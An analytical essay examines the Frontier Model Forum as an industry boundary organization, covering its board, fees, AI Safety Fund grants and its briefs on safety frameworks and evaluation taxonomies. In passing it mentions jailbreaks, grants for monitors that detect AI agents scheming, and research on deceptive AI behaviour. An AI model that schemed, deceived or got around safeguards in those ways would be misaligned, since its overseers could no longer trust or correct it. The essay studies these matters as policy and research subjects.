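# The Frontier Model Forum as an Industry Boundary Organization

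## What the Forum is and what makes a boundary organization

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit through which six American technology companies develop shared safety practices for the most capable AI models. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum publishes guidance on testing these models for dangerous abilities, gives grants to outside researchers, and runs a private channel for members to warn each other of threats. It cannot make law, but it talks regularly to lawmakers and comments on documents that US agencies are drafting. Its director testified before Congress in June 2026.

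Scholars who study how science and government interact use the term "boundary organization," which comes from the political scientist David Guston. He meant a body that stands between two social worlds, draws people from both, makes things both can use, and is accountable to each. The Forum clearly stands between AI developers and governments, but it is harder to say whether it is accountable to both.

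### From four companies to six

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced the Forum on 26 July 2023, the founding date given on its *Publications* page. Google published the announcement on its blog as *Frontier Model Forum*. The Forum's four objectives were to advance safety research, identify best practices for developing and deploying frontier models, share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics and civil society, and support uses of AI against large problems such as climate change and cancer. In its first year, it would focus on best practices, research, and secure ways to share safety information between companies and governments. The planned research included mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model works internally) and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check). The companies also promised a public library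 of tests for frontier models.

Governments were already working on AI safeguards when the Forum was founded. AIwire's *Frontier Model Forum* dates the founding to one week after President Biden met seven AI companies, including all four founders, to seek voluntary safeguards and discuss future regulation. In the announcement, the founders credited the US and UK governments, the European Union, the OECD and the G7, which had begun its Hiroshima process on AI, with important work on guardrails. They wanted the Forum to "help support and feed into existing government and multilateral initiatives", and named the G7 process, the OECD's work on AI risks and the US-EU Trade and Technology Council. The founders therefore expected from the start that governments would use the Forum's work. The timing can be read as a response to the president's request or as an attempt to write their own version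 of good practice before anyone else did. The announcement is consistent with both readings. In it, Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said both that the technology "requires oversight and governance" and that the Forum was well placed to act quickly.

The founders also had to define "frontier model", since only companies that developed and deployed one could join. They settled on large-scale machine-learning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this excluded all the founders' current products, because a model already in use cannot exceed the most advanced models in use. A company would have qualified only at the moment its next model surpassed all existing ones. Presumably nobody applied the definition that way, but it does show that the founders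 were thinking more about the next generation of models than the current one.

The Forum now uses a different test for membership. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use either a range of ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. In December 2026, a new model has to beat only those already in wide use by December 2025, so it can trail the current leader by several months and still count. The Forum says it wants the definition to be broad so that more companies able to contribute can take part.

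Both definitions are relative, so the threshold rises as the field improves. Legislators have mostly preferred a fixed number. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that EU law sets its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training a model), while California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. A relative definition never goes out of date, but a company cannot tell from its own records whether it has crossed a relative threshold, because the answer depends on everyone else's models. It can check a fixed threshold by counting its own computation.

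Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. According to the Forum, they had to show that they were building toward or deploying frontier models, and that they had a record of building safety measures into development. "Building toward" is looser than the 2023 wording, which asked for companies that already developed and deployed such models. The conditions on the Forum's *Membership* page go into more detail:

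- A member must have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale.
- It must acknowledge in public that these models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks.
- It must have a safety review process that can delay or suspend a release.
- It must support safety research, including evaluations by third parties.
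- It must take part in the Forum's work, and pay toward it, for at least three years.

Members must acknowledge the risks, so a developer that thinks talk of severe AI risk is overblown cannot join without publicly contradicting its own view. Any consensus the Forum reports is therefore among companies that had accepted the basic premise before they joined.

The membership has stayed at six. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the executive director's written testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026, named the same companies. In autumn 2026 the Forum released a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, included supportive quotes from executives at five members and none from Meta, though a missing quote is poor evidence that Meta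 has left.

Several major developers do not belong to the Forum. The most conspicuous is xAI, which makes the Grok models. In September 2026, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House safety pledge alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Duball does not list Amazon or Microsoft, both Forum members, as signatories, so the administration's group of major developers and the Forum's membership share only four companies. Every Forum member is American. Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China are not members, although *AI leaders pledge responsible tech development* (Mobile Marketing Magazine, 2024) lists them all among the companies that promised in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks.

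xAI is not a member of the Forum, but the safety framework it published on 31 December 2025 refers to "industry best practices from the Frontier Model Forum" (xAI, 2025). Its example is protocols for red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. The same sentence cites the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and an international ISO standard. xAI thus treated briefs from its rivals' trade body as the same kind of reference as a government agency's guidance.

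The Forum's aims have narrowed since 2023. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to facilitate information sharing among government, academia, civil society and industry. The aim of helping with climate change and cancer is gone, as is the founders' reference to "a wide range of potential risks". The Forum now concentrates on severe threats to public safety, above all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Harms such as discrimination or job losses are outside its main focus.

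The Forum had published eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports under its first mandate by the end of July 2026. For the second, it has helped direct more than $10 million to research through the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 with money from the four founders and several philanthropies. One grant helped fund a set of 322 questions that test whether a model can help troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. In March 2025, the member firms signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

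### Where the idea comes from

The theory of boundary organizations begins with the old philosophical problem of how to tell science from everything else. Philosophers looked for a method or property that all science shares. In the 1980s, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn instead studied how scientists draw the line, an activity he called boundary work. On this view, the line has real effects, but people draw it for reasons and can move it. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, explain that scholars first used the idea to describe how scientists protect their authority against fraud and pseudo-science.

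Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law, then applied the idea to government. Regulators who ask scientists how dangerous a chemical is must decide which parts of the question are scientific and which are political, and both sides can gain from where the line is drawn. Jasanoff found that blurring the line could produce better policy than insisting on a strict separation. But if people can move the line, politicians can put pressure on the science, and experts can present their preferences as facts. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, accepted that this flexibility may threaten important values and interests, and asked what keeps the line stable.

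Boundary objects are part of what makes a boundary organization. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" in 1989 in a study of a zoology museum in Berkeley, where professional biologists and amateur collectors worked with the same specimens and maps for different purposes. In Guston's example, a scientist can use a patent to prove who made a discovery first or to earn money from it, while a politician can count patents to see whether public research money is producing anything, and neither has to adopt the other's purpose. Standardized packages are related but more robust, and they change how people work on both sides of the boundary. Guston and colleagues give the example of model agreements for joint research between government scientists and private firms.

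Two of the Forum's main subjects look like boundary objects. One is the frontier AI framework, a published policy in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for, which results trigger action and which safeguards follow. The Forum describes it as a tool for managing the most severe risks from the most advanced models, and xAI (2026) uses its own to outline how it will mitigate significant risks from developing and releasing its models.

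A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which a developer must assess the model further or strengthen its safeguards. In a May 2025 brief, the Forum described a core threshold for biology as the point where a model's biological capabilities may call for further assessment, stronger safeguards, or both.

Engineers, legislators and researchers can all use a threshold even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. An engineer can use it to decide whether a model is ready for release, a legislator can write it into a bill, and a researcher can check whether anyone's tests would detect a model crossing it.

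Boundary objects have a weakness, though. They work only as long as people on both sides go on accepting them, and nothing about them settles how much blurring is too much. Guston proposed that an organization could do what an object could not. In the workshop report a boundary organization meets three criteria:

1. It gives people the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, to create and use boundary objects and standardized packages.
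2. People from both sides of the boundary take part in it, along with professionals who often mediate between them.
3. It exists at the frontier between the two worlds, with distinct lines of accountability to each.

The accountability requirement comes from principal-agent theory in economics, which Guston (1999) joined to the sociology of boundary work in *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science*. The theory studies what happens when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). The agent usually knows things the principal does not, and may do things the principal cannot see, so principals use incentives and monitoring. A boundary organization is an agent with two sets of principals, and it succeeds when it satisfies both. Depending on both keeps it stable, because it loses the support of one side if it moves too far toward the other.

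An outside authority can hold a boundary organization to account, which distinguishes it from an organization that only does what sociologists call boundary spanning. Many organizations keep up contacts with the authorities around them to win resources, spot opportunities or head off threats. The purpose of boundary spanning is to protect the organization from outside control, and it may even involve giving outsiders a part in the organization's decisions. The two kinds of organization can look much the same because both meet with officials and publish documents that officials read.

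The Health Effects Institute, one of the five cases at the December 1999 workshop, illustrates the arrangement. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the automobile industry jointly fund it to support and review research that bears on air pollution rules. The agency writes those rules and the carmakers must comply with them, so each has reason to doubt a study that the other paid for alone. An institute that depends on both has a strong incentive to produce research that neither can easily dismiss. Such dependence carries risks. Guston's other illustration, the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, had a reputation for neutrality, but a new Republican majority abolished it in 1995, mainly to show that it was serious about cutting spending.

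The theory is less settled than its popularity suggests. Guston and colleagues called it a hypothesis that such bodies help knowledge move between science and policy, and described their five cases as a check on whether the idea was plausible, not a formal test. White and colleagues noted in *Science and Public Policy* that researchers have since applied the theory to climate, health, agriculture and water. Bernstein and Compagnon (2017), in *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making*, found the term common enough in international relations to ask how useful it was there. The criteria are useful because an organization can fail them, whereas a label that fits every body where scientists and officials meet explains very little.

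### Developers, researchers and states

Guston's theory concerns the boundary between science and politics, while the Forum's boundary is between companies that build AI and states that may regulate them. Safety researchers work on both sides of this boundary, for the developers and for government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in the middle, at universities and non-profits. This changes the theory in several ways.

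The most obvious change is that one side has a financial stake in where the line is drawn. Scientists who advise a regulator may want funding and prestige, but the regulator's rules don't usually apply to them. A developer that helps define a dangerous capability also helps decide when it must delay its own product. The carmakers behind the Health Effects Institute are a closer parallel than the scientists in most of Guston's cases, but they paid for research on the effects of pollution, and the agency set the limits.

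The developers also hold most of the knowledge. They train the models, run the first tests and decide what to publish, so the principal-agent problem of hidden information is unusually severe for a government. Meserole told the House subcommittee that he had joined the Forum because the world would need trusted channels for sharing information "out from industry to the broader public and policy community". Such channels are useful if they work, but his description covers only information leaving industry. A body that answered to governments would also have to convey their demands to the developers.

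Safety researchers are harder to classify. The Forum's biology group met every two months with experts from inside and outside the member firms, and those meetings informed three of its briefs. This counts toward participation, but it does not make the researchers principals, because taking part in a meeting does not give them the power to hold the organization accountable. Guston's scheme has two sets of principals, and it is an open question whether independent researchers are a third set here or just people the Forum consults.

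The Forum also does boundary work, in Gieryn's sense, when it separates technical advice from policy. Meserole told the subcommittee that his comments would "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures" and would aim to inform debate. In the same testimony, he advised policymakers to strengthen existing information channels instead of creating new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. These suggestions may well be sensible, but they concern what the government should do, in an area where the Forum runs one of the existing channels. Setting thresholds also involves both technical and policy questions. Researchers can try to measure how much a model helps a novice with a pathogen, but how much help is too much depends on what risks a society will accept, which experiments can't determine.

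No published study appears to have applied Guston's term "boundary organization" to the Forum, so the case has to rest on his criteria and the public record. The Forum does well at making boundary objects and has some outside participation. It compares less favorably with the Health Effects Institute on accountability. The Environmental Protection Agency pays part of that institute's costs and could stop, whereas the Forum is funded by its members' fees, so a government would need some other way to hold it accountable.

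## Who funds and governs the Forum, and whom it answers to

The same six companies fund the Forum and appoint its board. No government, university or civil society group has a seat on the board. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for business leagues, chambers of commerce and trade associations. In October 2023, the founders called it an "industry body" in the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The Forum now calls itself an "industry-supported non-profit", which is accurate but understates the companies' control by making them sound more like donors.

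### The board and the missing advisers

The most detailed public record of how the Forum runs is its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, its first year. Siviq, a website that republishes non-profit filings, has a copy. There is one class of voting members, and each voting member appoints one director. The Forum's annual report of December 2025 lists the board:

- Nicole Foster, Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML
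- Michael Sellitto, Head of Global Affairs, Anthropic
- Owen Larter, Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind
- Polina Zvyagina, Director of AI Policy and Governance, Meta
- Natasha Crampton, Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer, Microsoft
- Sasha Baker, Head of National Security Policy, OpenAI

Four of the six board members' job titles are in policy or public affairs, and none is in safety research or security engineering. A reasonable explanation is that technical staff take part in the working groups and the board only has to decide what the Forum does and publishes. Still, people who handle their companies' relations with governments also oversee what the Forum tells governments.

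On its tax return, the Forum counted four of its five voting directors that year as "independent". For tax purposes, this roughly means that the organization does not pay them and they have no significant business dealings with it, so an executive on a member company's payroll can easily qualify. The fifth director was presumably Chris Meserole, the executive director, whom the return also lists as a director. He came from the Brookings Institution in October 2023. The company directors each worked an average of one hour a week, so Meserole and a small staff must do nearly all the work.

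The same return shows a conflict-of-interest policy, under which directors sign a statement every year, but no independent audit or whistleblower policy. Federal tax law requires neither, and a first-year organization with two employees might well not have arranged them yet. The Forum may have added both since.

Members must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, which rules out every safety non-profit, university and public agency, regardless of expertise. Outsiders can attend working groups or apply for grants, but only members can vote.

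The founders planned a formal role for outsiders. In the July 2023 launch text, they promised to set up an Advisory Board "over the coming months" to help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities. In October 2023, they again promised it for the coming months. In September 2024, the Forum's *Our mission* page still described a future "global advisory board" of leaders from across the field, including academia and civil society. By September 2026, the Forum had removed that sentence and left the rest of the page's governance passage almost unchanged. It does not appear to have ever named any board members or explained why it dropped the idea.

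The Forum may simply have lacked the staff to support an advisory board of eminent outsiders, since Meserole hired his first employee only in March 2024. The board would also have had little power, because advisers can't dismiss a director or withhold a fee. But they would have seen the Forum's plans early, and they could have resigned in public if they thought the companies were ignoring them. Nobody outside the member firms now has that early access or can protest in that way.

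### Fees, spending and lobbying

The Forum reports operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. Its tax return supports the first figure, showing exactly $2,000,000 in membership dues and about $1,100 from all other sources. On the return, the Forum labeled the same twelve months fiscal 2023.

The Forum doesn't publish its fee, but these numbers suggest a flat rate of $500,000 a year. At that rate, four founders would pay $2 million and six members would pay $3 million. The return also shows $500,000 still owed to the Forum at the end of June 2024, which would fit one late payment. If this guess is right, no company gets more influence by paying more than the others. The fee would also be trivial for any of the six, so membership could be worth the price even if the Forum is only slightly useful.

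The annual report gives spending only as percentages:

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 55% | 61% |
| Administration | 42% | 35% |
| Development | 3% | 4% |

In a non-profit's accounts, "development" usually means fundraising. The Forum seems to have meant recruiting members, since it used the word on its return to describe writing membership criteria and an application process. A 42% share for administration would look bad in an established charity, but it is less surprising in an organization that was hiring its first staff.

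According to the return, the Forum spent $1,026,420 in its first year, about half of what it took in. Staff cost about $402,000, outside lawyers $202,000, advertising $165,000 and travel $74,000. The Forum made no grants. The legal bill is large for a small body, but competitors who meet to agree on common practices have good reason to pay for antitrust advice.

The Forum also states that it does not lobby. Its tax status would allow it to, since business leagues may lobby freely if they properly handle the tax on dues spent on lobbying. On its tax return, the Forum confirmed that any lobbying it did was in-house and cost no more than $2,000, which is consistent with the statement. This doesn't mean much, however, because tax law defines lobbying mainly as attempts to influence legislation, and a technical comment on an agency's draft guidance generally doesn't count. Each of the six companies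 also has its own lobbyists, who are free to cite the Forum's briefs.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's grants come from a separate fund, the AI Safety Fund, which an outside organization ran for its first year and a half. The Forum's four founding companies announced the Fund in October 2023 with four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (later lists include his organization, Schmidt Sciences), and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded AI safety work. Together, the companies and donors committed over $10 million. The companies had promised the White House that summer to help outsiders find and report flaws in their systems, and they presented the Fund as part of keeping that promise.

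The donors have not published how much each gave. AllMind's *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring* reports one contribution, a $1 million grant from OpenAI's non-profit parent in 2024. This was the parent's largest grant that year, out of the $7.6 million shown on OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. Amazon and Meta are not on any list of donors, though their directors now sit on the board that oversees the Fund.

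The Meridian Institute, a non-profit consultancy that specialized in bringing opposing parties together, administered the Fund at first. It had support from an advisory committee of independent experts, people with grantmaking experience and experts from AI companies. The companies therefore had some involvement in the process but did not run it.

In the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024), Meridian said it had approached the first-round recipients itself instead of holding an open competition. Twelve of them received a total of $4 million for work on biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behavior by AI systems. Two of the Fund's early grants went to SecureBio, for the virology test mentioned earlier, and to Nemesys Insights, which wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether a model would help someone misuse bacteria. In December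 2025, a review of whether publishing the Nemesys prompts would be dangerous was still pending.

Grantees could study only models that a company had already deployed. This simplified administration, since researchers could buy access like any other customer. It also meant nobody could use the Fund's money to test a model while its developer was deciding whether to release it, which is when an outside result would matter most.

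The second round was an open competition. In the cybersecurity call, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), Meridian offered grants of $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. It told applicants that the Fund was "independent of its funders" and that critical views of those funders would not disqualify a proposal. A conflict-of-interest policy also applied. However, the call linked to the Forum's definition of a frontier model to explain what applicants should study.

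Proposals were due on 20 January 2025. On 12 May, before the winners were announced, the Meridian Institute (2025) said that it was closing because of a financial crisis. The Forum dates this announcement to June. The institute blamed its shrunken grants pipeline on policy shifts and a difficult funding climate for American non-profits. Nothing suggests that the companies pushed it out. The AI Safety Fund said on its website that the Forum would take over its management, and described the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage.

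The Forum awarded the second round of grants in November 2025 and listed the recipients that December in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Eleven recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, shared just over $5.2 million. They include Apollo Research, for monitors designed to detect scheming by AI agents; FAR.AI, for measuring the gap between models' safeguards and attackers' abilities; and Caltech, for detecting engineered proteins that mimic dangerous ones. SecureBio and Nemesys each received a second grant.

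The totals the Forum gives for the Fund don't quite match. The two grant rounds come to about $9.2 million, which is the safest figure for what they awarded to researchers. The Forum calls the Fund a "$10 million+" initiative on its *AI Safety Fund* page and a $12 million one in its annual report, which can both be true. If the donors gave $12 million, about $2.8 million is left for Meridian's costs and future grants, and the Forum confirms that some money remains. Meserole's letter at the front of the annual report is harder to reconcile with the grant total. He writes that the Forum and the Fund have "allocated more than $10m", at least $800,000 more than the two rounds. He may have counted running costs, money set aside for later projects, or the "direct funding to grantees" that the report mentions alongside the Fund, but the Forum gives no breakdown.

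### What the transfer means for grantees

Under Meridian, a researcher who embarrassed a funder could expect an outside body to decide on the next grant. Now the Forum decides, and directors from the companies whose models the grantees test oversee the Forum. There is no evidence that the Forum has interfered with anyone's work. The second-round applicants wrote their proposals under Meridian's rules, and because the Forum does not name its reviewers, it is unclear how much of the selection Meridian had finished before closing.

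The companies' influence over which questions get studied seems a greater danger than suppressed results. Grantees are mostly established groups with reputations and other donors, and a company that tried to bury an unwelcome finding would risk much worse publicity. But the Forum plans to spend its remaining funds on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", and the companies' view of what is urgent will shape that list. I can more easily imagine them paying for a better test of biological risk than for a study of whether Forum members follow their own safety policies. Repeat grants add to the pressure, because a group that hopes for a third one has a reason to propose work the Forum will like.

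The Forum has also changed some of its wording. In September 2024, one of its stated aims was to "advance independent research and science of frontier AI safety". The current version omits "independent" and refers to advancing the science of frontier AI safety and security. An earlier version of the Fund's page described the Fund as "administered independently" by Meridian. According to the current page, the Forum manages the Fund directly, though the page still describes the research as independent. The page no longer includes Meridian's assurance to critics of the funders, which the Forum could easily restore.

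### The accountability test

Guston's third criterion requires distinct lines of accountability to both sides. A practical test is to ask what each side could do if it thought the Forum was doing a bad job.

The companies could replace their directors, give Meserole new instructions, or leave once their three-year commitment ran out. If each member pays the same fee, which is a guess, one departure would cost the Forum a sixth of its revenue. Governments could ignore the Forum's publications, call Meserole to a hearing, or investigate the members under antitrust law. They have these powers over any organization in the country, but none gives an agency a say in what the Forum works on. Safety researchers could turn down a grant or stay away from a working group, and the Forum would carry on without them.

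The Health Effects Institute has a stronger arrangement. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers set it up in 1980 and have usually split its core budget about equally. Its directors do not represent the sponsors. The first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the research. A second committee, which has no part in choosing the research, reviews the finished studies, and the institute publishes the review with the results.

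This structure proved useful in the late 1990s, when industry groups attacked two studies behind the agency's new limits on fine particles in the air and demanded the underlying data. The institute arranged for scientists who had worked on neither study to reanalyze both, and in 2000 they reported that the original findings largely held up. Because carmakers paid half the institute's costs, they could not easily dismiss it as a tool of the regulator.

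The Forum differs on all these points. Its money comes only from industry, its directors work for the companies that fund it, and it describes no separate committee that reviews its briefs before publication. Some of these differences arise because the two organizations do different work. The institute funds studies of how pollution affects health, while much of what the Forum publishes describes what its members do and think, so the members have to be the source. The AI Safety Fund is a fairer comparison because it pays for research. Under Meridian, the Fund partly resembled the institute, with donors from outside the industry and an administrator between the companies and the researchers. It never had government money, and it has operated without that administrator since 2025.

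A critic can fairly say that a body answerable only to firms is a trade association. The Forum has the same tax category as one, its members pay and vote, and they pay partly for good relations with officials. On this view, the Forum is an ordinary business league with unusually technical publications, and "boundary organization" is a flattering name for it.

The best reply is that the Forum depends on governments even though they don't fund it. Its guidance is of little use to members if officials regard it as propaganda, so the Forum has to be accurate and restrained. Guston's idea was that losing either side's support should threaten the organization, and losing trust could threaten it just as losing funding could. A defender could add that companies will speak more openly about their weaknesses if no regulator is in the room.

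This argument has some merit, but I don't think it shows that the Forum passes Guston's test. Every trade association needs officials to believe it, so that need can't distinguish a boundary organization from a trade association. It also constrains only what officials can see, and while they can spot a sloppy brief, they can't see the board's decision to leave a brief unwritten. The members would still benefit from warning each other about threats if every government stopped listening, so the Forum could survive a loss of trust that would end the Health Effects Institute. The point about openness is a decent argument for keeping regulators out of the threat-sharing channel, but it doesn't explain why a panel of outsiders couldn't choose the grants.

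## How the Forum turns company practice into shared vocabulary

The Forum has a small budget and no legal powers, so whatever influence it has on governments comes mostly through its documents. In them, it gives common names to practices its members had already adopted separately. A company can then use the name in a policy and an official can use it in a rule, although they may mean different things by it.

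### From working group to brief

The biology workstream has the clearest public record. In its August 2024 progress update, the Forum reported that it had set up an internal standing group of biosafety experts and begun holding workshops with biosecurity experts from academia, industry and government. These expert meetings then took place every two months. A parallel group on cyberattacks consisted of people who lead threat modeling and testing, and the Forum did not mention any outside participants.

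The Forum's staff seem to do the writing, judging by its job notices. The *AI Biosecurity Manager* organizes the workshops, finds the experts and drafts the briefs, noting "both convergence and gaps across the industry". The *Head of AI Security* is responsible for "driving forward consensus viewpoints" on tests, thresholds and safeguards, and oversees drafting and revision. The *Head of AI Safety* oversees briefs for the website "and/or circulation among member firms" and partners, so some may never have been made public. According to its *AI-Bio Workstream* page, the Forum publishes material on biology only after domain experts have reviewed it, because details about biological threats could help an attacker.

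An appendix to the Forum's December 2024 biology taxonomy lists 18 public documents that describe or mention tests of AI models for biological risk. They give some idea of the material the Forum works from. Nine came from Forum members (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI), two from government AI institutes, and seven from other researchers.

Little is publicly known about who took part or how they argued. The Forum credits "a diverse group of external experts" for the biology taxonomy without naming any of them. It does not appear to have published attendance lists, dissenting views or a rule for settling disagreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether one company could block a sentence or whether the external experts liked the result.

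Some disagreements show in the wording. In a 2024 brief, the Forum wrote that there was no broad consensus on which risks to add to CBRN and cyber, and it postponed the question. In a 2025 report, it wrote that members "often differ" over outside testing, and it listed several options. Both responses left room for every position, which suggests that the Forum settles disputes by finding text that all six companies can accept. That would also explain why "may" and "as appropriate" appear so often.

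The Forum tried a more open process in autumn 2026, when it released its scale for rating jailbreaks and invited anyone to comment until 21 December. However, it had already published the scale as version 1.0, and it will review the comments "in consultation with our members".

### "Preliminary" and "emerging"

Of the eighteen issue briefs on the Forum's publications list, five have "preliminary" in the title, two have "emerging" and one has "early". None of the four preliminary briefs from 2024 and 2025 has a final version on the list.

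"Preliminary" means that the members agree for now and may change their minds. "Emerging" can describe a practice that a company has only considered, since the Forum explained in one report that it was describing approaches "used or considered" by various members. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025), the Forum called its account a snapshot of current practices and added that any method that rigorously links evidence to conclusions about safety "may be equally valid", so a member can do something different without breaking with the Forum's guidance.

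Neither word commits members to anything beyond what they accepted when they joined. This is partly honest labeling, because methods for testing AI models change quickly and a body that declared them settled would soon look foolish. But officials may read "industry best practice" as a description of what the companies do, when some of it describes only what they have discussed.

### What a company's framework should contain

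The Forum's most basic text is a brief of November 2024 that it lists as *Components of Safety Frameworks*. It has five parts:

1. **Risk identification.** The company identifies the severe risks its models could create, at least from CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. It explains how it studies them, for instance through threat modeling, which means working out how someone could use a model to cause harm.
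2. **Capability and risk thresholds.** It states when a model would need stronger safeguards, when the risk would be unacceptable without them, and why it chose those points.
3. **Capability and risk assessments.** It describes its tests and their timing. The Forum's examples include testing before and during training, or after every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in relevant capabilities.
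4. **Risk mitigation.** It describes the safeguards for each threshold, such as security against theft of the model and measures against misuse after release.
5. **Risk governance.** It explains how it makes sure that its own staff follow the framework, and how it can change the framework later.

The Forum drew this list from expert input, its members' published policies and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Footnotes match each component to the numbered commitments. The Forum also cited a similar list of common elements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Only a "handful" of companies had published frameworks by then. The Forum gave four examples, one from the start-up Magic and the others from three of its founding members, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the "industry practice" behind the brief was mainly that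 of these founding members.

Companies that signed the Seoul pledge were supposed to publish a framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, and they could use the five headings as an outline. By April 2025, twelve developers had published one, according to the Forum's introduction to its technical reports. Some might have written much the same thing without the brief, since the pledge already covered the same topics.

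A regulator could use the headings to compare frameworks, or require every large developer to address all five. It would quickly notice if a company had no plan for a dangerous test result, but it would learn much less about whether the plans were any good. For example, a company could fill in the second heading with a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years.

The fourth component contains the brief's strongest demand. If a model passes a threshold and the company has no effective safeguards, the company commits to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment". In the summary table, the Forum asks for a commitment to pause development *or* public deployment. A company could meet the table's version by delaying a release while continuing to train the model.

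The developer also sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the safeguards are effective. Under the brief, it should disclose outside input on its thresholds "as appropriate" and consider publishing information about its test results. The developer might make all these choices responsibly, but if it didn't, the brief would not help an outsider show that.

### Naming the tests

Developers used different terms for their tests, and sometimes the same term for different tests. The Forum tried to resolve this inconsistency in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* of December 2024, which classifies tests by method and by objective.

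The three methods are benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that lets researchers compare scores between models. The Forum took its definition of red-teaming from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, so some of the industry's vocabulary came from government. A controlled trial compares people who have access to a model with people who do not.

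The objectives are more useful, because they separate three questions that a single "safety score" can easily mix up:

| Type | What it measures | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal capability evaluation | The most a model can do that could cause harm, without its guardrails | Usually after the developer has trained the model to follow instructions but before it adds guardrails |
| Safeguard evaluation | How much harmful ability people can still reach with the guardrails on | After the developer adds guardrails, and again when it changes the model, its tools or the surrounding system |
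| Uplift study | How much better people do at a risky task with the model than without it | No set time |

In the Forum's example of an uplift study, one group gets an AI model and the other gets only web search, and both try to complete steps in making a pathogen. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second succeed, the uplift is ten percentage points, because 20% could succeed without the model.

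A model that refuses every dangerous question will do well on a safeguard evaluation no matter how much it knows. If someone finds a way around the refusals, the maximal capability result is a better guide to what they will get. A company can use the maximal capability evaluation to decide which safeguards it needs and the safeguard evaluation to find out whether they work. A regulator can demand both results and reject a report that gives only the more favorable one. This distinction is probably the clearest case of the Forum producing something that both companies and regulators can use.

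The taxonomy leaves the developer a good deal of freedom. It sets no pass mark and no minimum amount of testing. "Maximal" is also relative, because the Forum recommends testing against a specific kind of attacker, such as someone abusing the model through its normal interface or a thief who lacks the computing power or data to retrain it. The Forum advises against assuming an attacker with unlimited resources, which is sensible because such an attacker would have little need to steal a model. But the developer chooses which attacker to assume, and choosing a weaker one lowers the maximum that the tests find.

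NTI (2026), a security non-profit, describes a working group on biological tests that it runs with Concordia AI. The group distinguishes tests of a model, of a configured system, of safeguards and of changes in human performance. These categories are close to the Forum's, but they are common enough that the group may not have borrowed them. The group adds that none of these tests directly measures biological risk. A ten-point gain in a laboratory exercise is little help in estimating how many people want to make a weapon, or how many of them would fail at a later step. The Forum's phrase "safety evaluation" makes this limit easy to forget.

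### Outside checks

Under both briefs, a developer can do all the testing of its own product. The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* of August 2025 covers checks by outsiders and gives them three functions.

In **confirmation**, outsiders check the developer's own work. They can rerun its tests, ask whether the tests measure the right thing, or follow the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. For example, a reviewer might ask whether a bioweapons test measures the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of microbiology.

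In **robustness** assessments, outsiders use their own methods. The Forum mentions METR's tests of autonomous AI research and Apollo Research's work on detecting scheming. Outsiders can also try to break a model's safeguards.

**Supplementation** means that outside experts help the developer with its own testing. A biologist might design a new test, or extra staff might help during a busy period.

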